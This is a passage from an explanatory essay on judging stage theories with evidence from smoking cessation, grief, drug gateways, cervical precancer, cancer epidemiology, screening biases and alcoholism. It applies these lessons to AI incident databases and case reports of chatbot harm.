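| None | 18.8% | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Local risk | 41.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| How to test, with order form | 36.4% | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 54.5% | 18.7% | 35.8% |

The risk video helped undecided people make up their minds but had almost no effect on people who had already decided. The how-to video quadrupled orders among people planning to test, but it raised orders among the undecided only from 5.1% to 10.1%, which was not statistically significant.

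The how-to video was meant for people who had already decided to test, but it moved undecided people forward nearly as often as the risk video did. This result fits the theory less well, perhaps because learning that a test is cheap and easy is also a reason to decide on one.

Even so, a single scale of readiness does not easily explain the whole table. The two videos had similar effects on undecided people, so on such a scale they should also have had similar effects on people already planning to test. Instead, the how-to video raised orders in that group by about 24 percentage points and the risk video by about 2. This is good evidence for at least one real boundary, between deciding to test and testing. The experiment did not examine the earlier stages, and its result may not apply to giving up cigarettes, which is much harder than ordering a radon kit.

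### Stage-based help for smokers

Many more trials have tested stage-based help for smoking. *Systematic review of the effectiveness of stage based interventions* (2003) covered 23 randomised trials, eight of which reported results in favour of stage-based help. In *Stage-based interventions for smoking cessation*, Cahill and colleagues (2010) reviewed 41 trials with more than 33,000 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They defined success as not smoking for at least six months.

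Stage-based self-help made people about 32% more likely to succeed than usual care or an assessment alone, and stage-based counselling made them about 24% more likely to succeed than the comparison groups. These results don't show whether the stages add anything, because ordinary self-help and counselling work too. Testing that requires a trial that compares two versions of the same help, one with stages and one without.

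Only four of the 41 trials compared stage-based and standard versions of the same intervention. In two trials of self-help materials, people who received the stage-based version were 0.93 times as likely to succeed as those who received the standard one (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.39). In two trials of counselling, the ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference (0.82 to 1.22). These intervals are wide enough that a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. In six other trials, which compared stage-based self-help with any standard self-help, the ratio was 1.27, but the materials may have differed in more than their use of stages.

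Cahill and colleagues concluded that the value of adapting help to a smoker's stage was uncertain. They also found no support for restricting advice on quitting to people in the preparation and action stages. A doctor who trusted the stage model might advise only smokers who seemed ready and leave out most of the people who could benefit.

A trial that compares only people who have already enrolled cannot measure how many people a programme attracts. The University of Rhode Island argues that a programme's impact is its success rate multiplied by the share of people who join it, which is a reasonable measure. A programme that attracts half of all smokers and helps a tenth of them to quit does more good than one that attracts a twentieth and helps a fifth. Defenders of the model could therefore argue that these trials missed its main advantage, though a programme could also attract unready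 smokers with a friendly general message, without sorting them into five stages.

The trials do not prove that the stages are unreal. As Weinstein and colleagues point out, a theory can be right about its stages but wrong about what moves people between them, and help based on it will then fail. This is a fair point, but it also gives defenders an easy way to explain any failure. A trial can test a stage theory only if its supporters first say which help should work at which stage, as Weinstein's team did before the radon experiment.

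### The five stages of grief

The psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross proposed the best-known stage theory in *On Death and Dying* (1969). Its five stages are denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. She based them on interviews with dying people, and only later wrote a book about bereavement (Avis, Stroebe and Schut, *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*, 2021). In a survey cited in that paper, 30% of the general public thought it definitely true that grief moves through predictable stages from denial to acceptance, and another 38% thought it probably true. In an Italian survey, 94.8% of respondents endorsed the idea (*Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs*, 2026).

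The first major test came almost four decades after the book. In *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007) studied 233 bereaved people in Connecticut at intervals from one month to two years after the death. They measured disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance. This list comes from a related tradition of bereavement research and has yearning in place of Kübler-Ross's bargaining.

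Psychiatric News gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 (less than once a month) to 5 (several times a day). The peaks in the last column come from the researchers' models of how each response rose and fell.

| Response | Average score, months 1–6 | Average score, months 12–24 | Peak after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 | 1 month |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 | 4 months |
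| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 | 5 months |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 | 6 months |
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 | Still rising at 24 months |

Acceptance was the most common response among these mourners throughout the two years, followed by yearning. This contradicts the usual picture of grief, in which disbelief dominates at first and acceptance comes at the end. Yearning was much more common than disbelief even at the start, and anger never dominated.

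The five responses did, however, peak in exactly the order that the theory predicts. To compare the peaks, the researchers rescaled each response to run from 0 to 1, which made a small rise in anger look as large as a big rise in yearning.

Both sides could therefore cite the study in their favor. Patient Care, a medical news outlet, reported that the investigators had "debunked" the stage theory. Holly Prigerson, the senior author, said in Dana-Farber's *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning* that the study "confirms what people have suspected". She told Psychiatric News that the results "both confirm and disconfirm the stage theory of grief". Each side had a different theory in mind. The results count against a theory in which each response dominates in turn, but they fit one that predicts only the order of the peaks.

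That order is less impressive than it sounds, because some of it was easy to predict without any stages. Prigerson said that the odds of its arising by chance were minuscule, and a random guess among the 120 possible orders of five peaks would be right less than 1% of the time. But people who gradually recover will show most acceptance at the end, and disbelief is likely to be strongest soon after the news. That leaves only the order of yearning, anger and depression in doubt, and a guess would get that right one time in six. Their peaks were also just a month apart, in a study that assessed people in three broad periods over two years.

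The peaks also describe a group average, which may not match anyone's experience. Suppose half the mourners become angry in the fifth month but never depressed, while the other half become depressed in the sixth month but never angry. Average anger would peak before average depression, even though nobody moved from one to the other. To support a stage theory, researchers would have to show that individuals made the transition.

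The sample may have made acceptance look more common than it usually is. The researchers contacted 575 people, and those in the deepest distress may have been less willing to take part. About 84% of the participants had lost a husband or wife, mostly to illness, and many had had time to prepare. The researchers excluded people with severe, prolonged grief and those who had lost someone to murder or suicide. A supporter of the stages could also argue that some participants went through denial when they heard the diagnosis, before the study began.

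Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, repeated the test with a more ethnically diverse group of young adults, some of whom had lost people to violence. FORRT, which keeps an online record of replications, lists the outcome as mixed, with limited support for the stages. Distress rose again and acceptance fell as the second anniversary of the death approached. A stage theory can allow people to move backwards, but the cause here seems to have been the anniversary, which has nothing to do with the stages.

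Avis and colleagues also review critics who object that some people never reach acceptance and that well-being tends to swing back and forth after a loss. Kübler-Ross eventually agreed with much of this. In her book on bereavement, she and David Kessler wrote that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief" and that not everyone goes through all of them. This version is easier to believe, but it drops most of what made the theory testable. The original version can also harm mourners who do not follow the stages, because they may think they are grieving wrongly.

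Research on quitting smoking and on grief suggests the same precautions for any stage theory. Whoever proposes the theory should mark each boundary between stages by an event, such as setting a date to quit, rather than by a cut-off on a scale. Researchers should follow individual cases over time, including those that stop or turn back, and check whether a remedy that works at one stage fails at another. They should also agree in advance on which results would count against the theory, or its supporters and critics may both claim the same evidence.

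## What did epidemiology learn about the steps that lead to disease?

Epidemiologists study how often health problems occur in a population, and why. Like the psychologists who studied smokers and mourners, they often find that one condition regularly comes before another, and must work out whether the first causes the second. Teenage drug use, cervical precancer and the rise of cancer with age are three cases in which the order seemed clear but its explanation did not.

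### The gateway hypothesis

According to the gateway hypothesis, using milder, usually legal drugs leads people to use illegal and more addictive ones. The classic evidence comes from Denise Kandel, who surveyed 5,468 high school students in New York State in the autumn of 1971 and again five to six months later. She also contacted 985 final-year students after they graduated. In *Stages in Adolescent Involvement in Drug Use* (1975), she described four stages: beer or wine, then cigarettes or hard liquor, then marijuana, then other illegal drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and heroin.

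Between the two school surveys, 27% of the students who smoked and drank took up marijuana, compared with 2% of those who had used no legal drug. Of the marijuana users, 26% went on to other illegal drugs, compared with 4% of students who had used only legal drugs and 1% of those who had used nothing. Over the same months, 55% of the marijuana users stayed at the same level and 19% went back to legal drugs alone. Students who cut down generally went back through the same steps in reverse order.

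Kandel also reported that different factors were related to drug use at each stage, as a stage theory requires. But she thought the stages were "probably culturally determined" and that only studies of other cultures could show to what extent. She could match only 66% of the students in the first survey to their answers in the second. The unmatched students included more drug users, so she adjusted the figures to account for this.

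As Oxford University Press' *The Gateway Theory of Drug Use* explains, Kandel and Richard Jessor later divided the hypothesis into three claims: that people start using drugs in a typical order, that using one drug predicts a higher risk of using the next, and that using the earlier drug causes people to use the later one. The New York surveys support the first two claims but don't show whether the third is true.

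*The Mental Health Risks of Adolescent Cannabis Use* lists three possible reasons why some cannabis users go on to other drugs. Cannabis may change the brain in a way that makes other drugs more attractive. Cannabis users may meet dealers who also sell other drugs, in which case the black market would be the gateway rather than cannabis itself. Or teenagers who try cannabis early may be those who would have tried other drugs anyway.

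### A common cause instead of a gateway

In 2002 Andrew Morral, Daniel McCaffrey and Susan Paddock showed that the last of these explanations could account for the American pattern by itself. In their mathematical model, people differ in their general propensity to use drugs, and they usually have a chance to try marijuana before harder drugs. The model assumes that using marijuana has no effect on later drug use. It still reproduced the usual order of drug use, the higher risk of harder drug use among marijuana users, and the finding that heavier marijuana users are more likely to go on to harder drugs.

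For example, suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are keen to try drugs and 800 are not. At 15, when cannabis becomes available, 90% of the keen teenagers and 10% of the others try it. At 18, when cocaine becomes available, 30% of the keen teenagers try it, whether or not they have used cannabis, and none of the others do. Of the 260 cannabis users, 54 go on to take cocaine, or 21%. Of the 740 who never used cannabis, 6 take cocaine, or 0.8%. Cannabis users are about 26 times as likely as non-users to take cocaine, and nine in ten cocaine users tried cannabis first, even though the same 60 people would have taken cocaine if cannabis had never existed.

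Some of this propensity may be inherited. According to *Using Mendelian randomization to explore the gateway hypothesis*, twin studies attribute 21% to 72% of the variation in substance use to genes, and the genetic influences on different drugs overlap considerably.

The model showed that a common cause could by itself produce the order in which people start using drugs, but it did not rule out a gateway effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers needed to compare places where the supply of drugs differed. If people start using hard drugs mainly because they used cannabis first, hard drug use should be rare where cannabis use is rare.

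Louisa Degenhardt and colleagues tested the gateway pattern of drug use in 2010 with surveys from 17 countries. In a passage that Drug Policy Facts reproduces, they report that in Japan, where cannabis, tobacco and alcohol were less common, more people had used other illegal drugs than had used cannabis. Countries differed in how strongly the use of early drugs predicted the use of later ones and in how many people broke the usual order, depending partly on how common each drug was. They concluded that the pattern at least partly reflects common causes, so preventing the use of a gateway drug may do little to reduce the use of later ones.

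In *Prevalence and correlates of atypical patterns of drug use progression*, Myers, van Heerden and colleagues analysed a national survey of 4,351 South African adults and found that 36% of cannabis users had broken the usual order. Earlier surveys of whole populations had put the figure at 3% to 5% of drug users. Part of the difference arises because Myers and colleagues also counted people who had used medicines to get high before they drank or smoked. But people who broke the order were no more likely to develop a substance use disorder, which is hard to explain if the early steps cause most of the harm.

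A later study, *Association of Cohort and Individual Substance Use With Risk of Transitioning* by Degenhardt, Bharat and colleagues, suggests that substance use among a person's peers also matters. It analysed interviews with 90,027 people in 25 countries. For every additional 10% of a person's age group who drank alcohol, that person's odds of starting to use drugs rose by 28%, even after adjusting for their own drinking and drug use.

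### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the gateway hypothesis answer that a common cause need not be the only cause. Their best evidence comes from animal experiments, in which the experimenter decides which animals receive which drug, so the animals' own propensities cannot explain the result. *Redox-based epigenetic status in drug addiction* describes an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which mice responded more strongly to cocaine if they had received nicotine first. Giving the drugs in the opposite order had no such effect. Li, Bu and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of Metabonomic for a Gateway Drug*, also found that nicotine strengthened the response to cocaine, using a dose of cocaine just large enough to make mice prefer the place where they had received it.

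The human data are at least consistent with these experiments. *Polysubstance use in the U.S. opioid crisis* cites an analysis by Denise and Eric Kandel in which cocaine users who had smoked first had the highest rate of cocaine dependence. The experiments show that nicotine can make cocaine more rewarding, but not that smoking leads teenagers to try it, because teenagers, unlike laboratory mice, have to obtain the drug themselves and decide to break the law.

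Studying twins is one way to control for a common cause in people. Twins who grow up together share a home and either half or all of the genes that differ between people, so if only one starts using a drug early, the other shows roughly what would have happened without the early start. *Modulation of the Endocannabinoid System* reports that a twin study by Michael Lynskey and colleagues found higher odds of later cocaine use after early cannabis use. Kandel herself objected that other influences, such as different life experiences, might explain this. In a Finnish study of more than 4,100 twins, early smoking was the strongest predictor of later drug use, even within pairs in which only one twin had smoked early. But *FinnTwin12 Cohort*, a review of that project, says it is uncertain whether smoking was the cause.

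The twin and animal studies make a modest gateway effect plausible, at least for nicotine. Such an effect would not explain why the order in which people start using drugs varies between countries, but differences in drug supply easily explain it.

### Precancer of the cervix in New Zealand

Cervical intraepithelial neoplasia 3 (CIN3) is a patch of severely abnormal cells on the surface of the cervix that have not yet invaded deeper tissue. Doctors normally remove it, so they seldom learn what would have happened without treatment. The best evidence comes from New Zealand, where doctors seriously wronged patients by leaving their CIN3 untreated.

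Between 1965 and 1974, the National Women's Hospital in Auckland withheld treatment from many women with CIN3. Herbert Green, who led the study, doubted that these lesions usually became cancer, and many of the women did not know they were research subjects. A judicial inquiry examined the study in 1987 and 1988 and arranged independent reviews for the women whose care remained in doubt. The Cartwright Inquiry's *Medical Response* describes the later analysis of the women's records as an ethical use of data from an unethical experiment.

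Margaret McCredie and colleagues published that analysis as *Natural history of cervical neoplasia and risk of invasive cancer in women* (2008). They re-examined the original tissue samples and traced 1,063 women through cancer and death registers. The table compares women who had only a small diagnostic biopsy with women who had adequate treatment.

| Group | Women | Developed invasive cancer within 30 years | 95% confidence interval |
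|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy only | 143 | 31.3% | 22.7–42.3% |
| Biopsy only, with disease still present within two years | 92 | 50.3% | 37.3–64.9% |
| Adequate or probably adequate treatment | 593 | 0.7% | 0.3–1.9% |

About two-thirds of the women in the biopsy group did not develop cancer in 30 years, but the risk was about 98% lower among the treated women. An early stage can therefore cause a later one even though most cases never get that far. The many women who stayed well do not show that the lesion was harmless.

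The effect of removing the lesion is much stronger evidence that the lesion leads to cancer than the order of events is. If the two had only shared a common cause, removing the lesion would not have changed the risk of cancer.

The comparison was not randomized, and McCredie and colleagues judged whether treatment had been adequate partly from later smear tests, which favours the treated group. Surgeons also remove some tissue around the lesion, so the operation may prevent cancers that would have begun nearby. But these problems are unlikely to explain a risk more than 40 times as high.

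Lesions can also disappear without treatment. *CIN III lesions and regression* cites studies in which 26% to 38% of them did. The Manchester cohort, a study of 49,655 women who attended for routine smears, provided indirect evidence of this. *Cervical HPV infection and neoplasia in a large population-based prospective study* reports that women were more likely to have CIN3 the longer it had been since their last normal smear, but only up to about five years. If lesions never disappeared, that likelihood should have kept rising.

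The lesion also looked more dangerous the longer researchers followed patients. According to *CIN III lesions and regression*, between 0.2% and 4% of cases turn into cancer within a year. Among the New Zealand women whose disease persisted, 31% had cancer after ten years and about 50% after thirty. Researchers who stopped after one year might have concluded that the lesion was nearly harmless. Accounts of AI risk are hard to test for a similar reason, because hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots for only a few years.

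### Counting the steps to cancer

Researchers have also tried to infer stages from only the rate at which a disease becomes common. Armitage and Doll (1954) began *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis* with the observation that the death rate from cancer rises with about the sixth power of age between the ages of 25 and 74. A person of 70 is therefore about 2⁶, or 64, times as likely to die of cancer in a given year as a person of 35.

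Armitage and Doll explained this by supposing that a cell has to undergo several rare changes, such as mutations, before it becomes cancerous. *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression* gives a simple version of the reasoning, in which a cancer needs *k* changes, each with the same small probability *u* of happening in any year.

1. By age *t*, the probability that a particular change has happened is about *ut*.
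2. The probability that *k* − 1 particular changes have all happened is about (*ut*)ᵏ⁻¹.
3. The final change then has a probability *u* of happening in the next year.
4. Multiplying these gives the rate of new cancers at age *t*:

rate ≈ (*ut*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *u* = *u*ᵏ × *t*ᵏ⁻¹

The rate therefore rises with age to the power *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of changes. A sixth power implies seven changes, and Armitage and Doll settled on six or seven.

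This curve does not show whether the changes have to come in a particular order. The calculation above assumes that the first *k* − 1 changes can happen in any order. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* gives the formula for a fixed order, which divides the rate by 1 × 2 × … × (*k* − 1). For seven changes, the rate is 720 times lower but still rises with the sixth power of age. If each change were also about 2.6 times as frequent, the two curves would be identical. Nobody knew in advance how frequent the changes were, so researchers could not work out the order from the death rates.

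The curve also doesn't determine the number of stages. Three years later, *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) proposed that two might be enough. In such a model, a cell that has undergone the first change multiplies faster than its neighbours, so more and more cells are at risk of the second. If these cells double in number every 5.8 years, the risk rises 64-fold between the ages of 35 and 70, as it does with seven changes. By the age of 50, the risk has risen about 6-fold with two changes and 8.5-fold with seven, but this difference disappears if the cells' growth slows a little with age.

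The number of steps that lead to cancer is still in dispute. *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, which uses registries covering almost half the American population, argues that a single event limits the rate at which cancer develops. The rate of new cancers also peaks at around age 80 and then falls, whereas the original model predicts that it will keep rising. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* argues that the data contradict the model. The model assumes, among other things, that each change is irreversible and equally likely at any age.

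Experiments provided better evidence of stages in cancer than death rates did. *Modeling tumor evolutionary dynamics* describes how researchers painted chemicals on animals' skin and often found more tumours after two different chemicals in succession than after one alone. In 1949, Berenblum and Shubik concluded from such experiments that one kind of chemical starts a tumour and another makes it grow. The experiments, like the radon videos in Ohio, showed that different transitions had different causes.

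Like a rising death rate, a rising number of AI incidents can have more than one explanation. The number might grow faster every year because agents pass through several stages before they fail, or because each agent fails in a single step and companies keep deploying more agents.

### What screening does to early stages

How often an early stage is recorded also depends on how hard people look for it. Screening programmes, which test people without symptoms, distort the apparent course of a disease in two ways.

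The first is lead-time bias. Lead time is the interval between the day a test finds a disease and the day symptoms would have revealed it. *Estimating the Benefits of Oral Cancer Screening* gives the example of a test that finds a patient's cancer three years early but doesn't change the age at which the patient dies. The patient appears to have survived three years longer, although only the date of diagnosis has changed. The effect can be substantial, since *Evaluation of the Slovenian Breast Cancer Screening Programme* reports an estimated median lead time of 1.23 years.

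Lead time also makes a disease seem to become more common. Suppose that 100 people a year develop symptoms of a cancer, and that a new annual test can find it up to two years earlier. The first round of tests finds everyone who would have developed symptoms in the next two years. The records show 200 cases instead of 100, even though nobody's health has changed. Duffy and Parmar (2013), in *Overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening*, simulated a more realistic programme, in which women aged 50 to 69 had a test every two years. Screening's only effect in the simulation was an average lead time of 40 months, but the number of recorded cancers changed greatly.

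Length bias is the tendency of screening to find a disproportionate share of slow cases. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that a test finds tumours in proportion to how long they are detectable before they cause symptoms. Suppose that 100 fast tumours and 100 slow ones begin each year, and that the fast ones are detectable for one year and the slow ones for four. On any given day there are 100 detectable fast tumours and 400 slow ones. In a single round of screening, 80% of the tumours found would be slow, although only half of all new tumours are. The average detectable period would appear to be 3.4 years instead of 2.5.

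In the extreme case, called overdiagnosis, a test finds a tumour that would never have made the patient ill. Such cases make the early stage look more common and less dangerous. They also make treatment look more successful, because these patients would have stayed well without it.

An AI company that began scanning conversations for early signs of delusion would face the same problems. It would record a sudden increase in early cases, and a sample of users on any one day would overrepresent those whose beliefs were changing slowly.

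Epidemiologists reduce these biases by comparing deaths in whole populations with and without screening, instead of measuring survival from diagnosis. In a randomised trial, they can measure from the day they assign people to a group, which doesn't depend on how early a test finds the disease. To estimate overdiagnosis, they can compare the total number of cancers in screened and unscreened groups several years after screening stops, as *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* describes. By then, cancers that screening merely found early should have appeared in the unscreened group too, so any remaining excess consists of cancers that would not have come to light without screening.

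## What can case reports and incident counts show about a sequence?

Nobody records harm from AI as completely as health services record cancers and deaths, so researchers can't compare whole populations the way epidemiologists do. Most of the evidence about how this harm develops comes from case reports, which reconstruct what happened before somebody was hurt, and from databases of incidents reported in the news. Both include cases because someone was harmed, so they rarely cover cases that began the same way and ended well.

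### Jellinek's phases of alcoholism

An influential account of alcoholism illustrates the problem. In May 1945 the Grapevine, the magazine of Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), printed a questionnaire about 36 experiences, from getting drunk for the first time to reaching one's "lowest point". Readers wrote down how old they were when each first happened to them. The editors then asked E. M. Jellinek, a researcher at Yale University, to analyse the replies.

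Jellinek (1946), in *Phases in the Drinking History of Alcoholics*, reported that the magazine had a circulation of about 1,600 and that 158 members replied. He used 98 of the replies, all from men. He excluded 28 from members of one AA group who had recorded only their averages, 17 that gave no ages, and 15 from women, who were too few to analyse separately and whose answers differed greatly from the men's. *Bunky's Doodle*, from Rutgers University Libraries, describes the 98 replies as "hand-chosen", which seems unfair, since Jellinek gave a reason for every exclusion. Leaving out the women may not have mattered much, since a later study, *The clinical course of alcohol-related problems*, found that the problems followed a largely similar course in men and women.

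The more serious problem is that everyone who replied had become an alcoholic and joined AA. The sample therefore excluded heavy drinkers who cut down by themselves, died before they sought help, or never developed a serious problem. It could show what alcoholics had been through, but not how many drinkers who reach one phase go on to the next.

Jellinek was aware of part of this problem and wanted data on moderate drinkers for comparison. He had only his colleague Anne Roe's informal interviews with 31 scientists, one of whom did not drink. Those who had ever been drunk first got drunk at an average age of 19, compared with 18.8 for the alcoholics. Getting drunk as a teenager was apparently just as common among moderate drinkers, even though it looks ominous in an alcoholic's history. Several of the scientists had also had blackouts. None had experienced "loss of control", the inability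 to stop after one or two drinks, whereas all 98 alcoholics had.

Jellinek tentatively treated loss of control as the basic phase of alcoholism and suggested it might be enough for alcoholism to develop. His data do not show this. A man who lost control at 25 and recovered without help at 30 would have had no reason to join AA, and 30 scientists are too few to show how common such men are.

Jellinek was more careful about the order of events. The men first gave up drinking for a time ("going on the wagon") at an average age of 30.7, and first tried to control it by changing when or how they drank at 32.7. Jellinek concluded that the two events did not belong to different phases. Of the 63 men who had done both, 38% started both at the same age, 35% went on the wagon first, and 27% changed their pattern first. The average ages differed because the men who went on the wagon first waited seven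 years before trying the other method, while the men who changed their pattern first waited only 2.4.

The order of loss of control and weekend drinking bouts was just as unclear. Of the 74 men who reported both, 27 began the bouts first, 26 lost control first, and 21 gave the same age for both.

Jellinek thought the phases held for most people, and that nearly all the exceptions were either men who started drinking heavily late in life or 22 men he believed were psychologically disturbed before they drank. But he identified these 22 by signs such as blackouts and daytime drunkenness between the ages of 15 and 17, which he considered too early. He was therefore explaining unusual sequences partly by the fact that they were unusual.

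### Hindsight and the clinician's illusion

Half of the men had reached their lowest point within the year before they filled in the questionnaire, but their first blackout had come at an average age of 25, about 15 years before the average age at the lowest point. People who know how something turned out tend to see the outcome as predictable, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A man who had become an alcoholic might remember a drink he sneaked at 22 as the start of his decline, while a moderate drinker would have forgotten a similar one.

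AA members also often heard one another's histories, which may have taught them what a typical decline looked like. Members had chosen the 36 experiences because they already considered them significant, and had listed many in roughly the expected order. Jellinek saw that the list could have influenced the replies, but thought they varied too much for it to have had much effect. He also trusted members to be truthful with their own group, though honest members could still misremember.

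Chat transcripts and AI agent logs are dated, which partly solves this problem. But someone who knows how a case ended still has to decide which earlier message was the first sign of trouble. One remedy is to mix in records of cases that ended well, remove the endings from all of them, and ask readers to mark the early signs of trouble.

Even a doctor who takes perfect notes can get a false impression of how an illness usually develops. In 1984 Patricia Cohen and Jacob Cohen named this the "clinician's illusion". As with length bias in cancer screening, long illnesses are overrepresented among the patients doctors see at any one time. Suppose 100 people develop a disorder every year, and it lasts one month in 90 of them and 20 years in the other 10. On any given day, 7 or 8 people have the short form and 200 have the long one. A doctor who sees a cross-section of these patients will find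 that 96% have the long form, although 90% of people who develop the disorder recover within a month.

Jellinek described a similar error. General hospitals reported an average age of 43 to 45 for men with alcoholic diseases, but they counted a man again each time he returned. The men in Jellinek's sample who had been in hospital were 36.8 on average when first admitted.

The problem also affects modern research. Slade and Longden (2015), in *Empirical evidence about recovery and mental health*, examined a review of 50 studies of schizophrenia, which concluded that about one in seven people recover. Only four of the studies, with 434 of the 8,994 participants, recruited people from the general population. The rest recruited through hospitals and clinics, which people with milder problems are less likely to attend. Slade and Longden argue that the review therefore made the outlook seem too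 bleak. They are probably right about the direction of the error, but its size is hard to estimate because so few participants came from outside the health services.

### Order without causation

Even a complete and accurate set of case histories can show a regular order when the earlier event has no effect on the later one. For example, one explanation of the drug sequence behind the gateway hypothesis is that different drugs become available at different ages. A regular order can also appear because one event is more common than the other.

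Suppose that a company's AI agents make small mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong person, at a rate of 0.2 a month, or about one every five months. They also make serious mistakes, such as deleting a database, at a rate of 0.002 a month, or about one every 42 years. The rates never change, and a small mistake doesn't make a serious one any more likely. If *a* is the higher rate and *b* the lower one, the probability that an agent's first small mistake comes before its first serious one is:

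P(small first) = *a* / (*a* + *b*) = 0.2 / 0.202 ≈ 0.99

An investigator would not see all these cases, since many of the serious mistakes would be decades away. Suppose that the investigator studies only agents that make both kinds of mistake within *T* months. The probability becomes:

P(small first | both within *T*) = [1 − e^(−*bT*) − *b*/(*a* + *b*) × (1 − e^(−(*a* + *b*)*T*))] / [(1 − e^(−*aT*)) × (1 − e^(−*bT*))]

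The numerator is the probability that a serious mistake happens within *T* months, minus the probability that one happens within *T* months and before any small mistake. The denominator is the probability that both kinds of mistake happen within *T* months. For 24 months, the ratio is 0.0370 / 0.0465, or about 80%.

Among 100,000 such agents, about 4,650 would make both kinds of mistake within two years, and about 3,700 of those would make the small mistake first. An investigator who read all 4,650 case histories might easily conclude that small mistakes lead to large ones.

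To find out whether small mistakes lead to serious ones, the investigator would need to count the time in which nothing went wrong. The agents would make about 980 serious mistakes in the 491,000 months before their first small one and about 3,700 in the 1,852,000 months after it, which is about 0.002 a month in both periods. If small mistakes led to serious ones, the rate would be higher in the second period. But a higher rate would not prove the link, because badly designed agents might make more mistakes of both kinds.

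Cases in the expected order are weak evidence for a stage theory, but exceptions can be strong evidence against it. Suppose the small mistake comes first in 95% of cases if the theory is true and in 80% if the two mistakes are independent. Each case in the expected order then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and each case in the reverse order has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. One reversed case therefore cancels out about eight cases in the expected order. Anyone who collects case reports to support a sequence should search just as hard for exceptions.

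### Looking backwards and forwards

Researchers can use case reports to estimate the share of bad endings that passed through an early stage. People often confuse this with the share of early-stage cases that end badly, which is the figure needed for a warning system.

The table shows two imaginary groups of a million chatbot users. In each group, 100 people come to serious harm, and 90 of them first went through stage 1 of some theory. The groups differ only in how many other users went through stage 1.

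| | Stage 1 is uncommon | Stage 1 is common |
|---|---|---|
| Went through stage 1 and came to harm | 90 | 90 |
| Went through stage 1 and did not | 99,910 | 899,910 |
| Did not go through stage 1 and came to harm | 10 | 10 |
| Did neither | 899,990 | 99,990 |
| Share of harmed users who went through stage 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Risk of harm after stage 1 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Risk of harm without stage 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

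In the first group, stage 1 multiplies the risk of harm by about 80, although more than 99.9% of the people who reach it are not harmed. In the second group, stage 1 does not change the risk. Someone who collected only cases of harm could not tell the groups apart, because 90 out of 100 harmed people in each had reached stage 1. They would also have to find out how common stage 1 is among users who were not harmed, as Jellinek tried to do with Roe's scientists.

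Research on alcohol shows how much the two views can differ. *Clinical course of alcoholism in 636 male inpatients* looked backwards. Interviewers asked men who were already dependent on alcohol when each of 21 events had first happened. The men generally reported heavier drinking in their late twenties, trouble in several areas of life in their early thirties, then a feeling of lost control, followed by worse problems at work and with other people.

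*Five-Year Clinical Course Associated With DSM-IV Alcohol Abuse or Dependence* followed people forward for five years, including 288 with alcohol abuse, at the time the milder of two official diagnoses. At the end, 55% of the 288 still had at least one symptom of abuse or dependence, but only 3.5% (about 10 people) had become dependent. Of 760 people who began with neither diagnosis, 2.5% (about 19) had become dependent, so most of the new cases of dependence came from the group without a diagnosis. Some of these people may have passed through abuse between the interviews, and five years may be too short to see slow cases. Still, the inpatients' histories could not have shown that so few people with the milder diagnosis would soon develop the more severe one.

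### Databases of AI incidents

Three public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Volunteers submit news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors check them and group them into incidents. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository works similarly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that gathers news articles and uses language models to classify them.

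The choice of database greatly affects the count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also held 5,312 "hazards" that could have caused harm. The OECD's software groups only articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count an event again if the event returns to the news later. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AIID.

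The counts also depend on what an entry contains. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Without duplicates and articles about the problem in general, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AIID, matching entries rose from 2 to 12, but the estimated number of harmful events rose from 2 to at least 10,014. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase in events, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts.

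Missing and imprecise dates also make a sequence hard to study. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with companies' financial filings. For 865 of those, they could not find out when the harm began and had to use the date listed in the database. In Jiao and colleagues' data, the entries from AIAAIC and the AIID give only a year. A timeline built from such records may show the order in which journalists learned of events instead of the order in which they happened.

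### From an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass through before it appears in a database.

- Somebody has to detect the harm. People who slowly lose the habit of making decisions without a chatbot may not notice that anything is wrong.
- Somebody has to attribute it to AI. A person whose bank refuses a loan may never learn that an algorithm made the decision.
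- A record of the harm has to exist and survive.
- Somebody who has the record has to disclose it. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, and governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism.
- The database has to capture the report, which is more likely if it is in English and attracts wide attention.
- The report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The AIID, for instance, records harmful "events", which a slow change in society may never produce.

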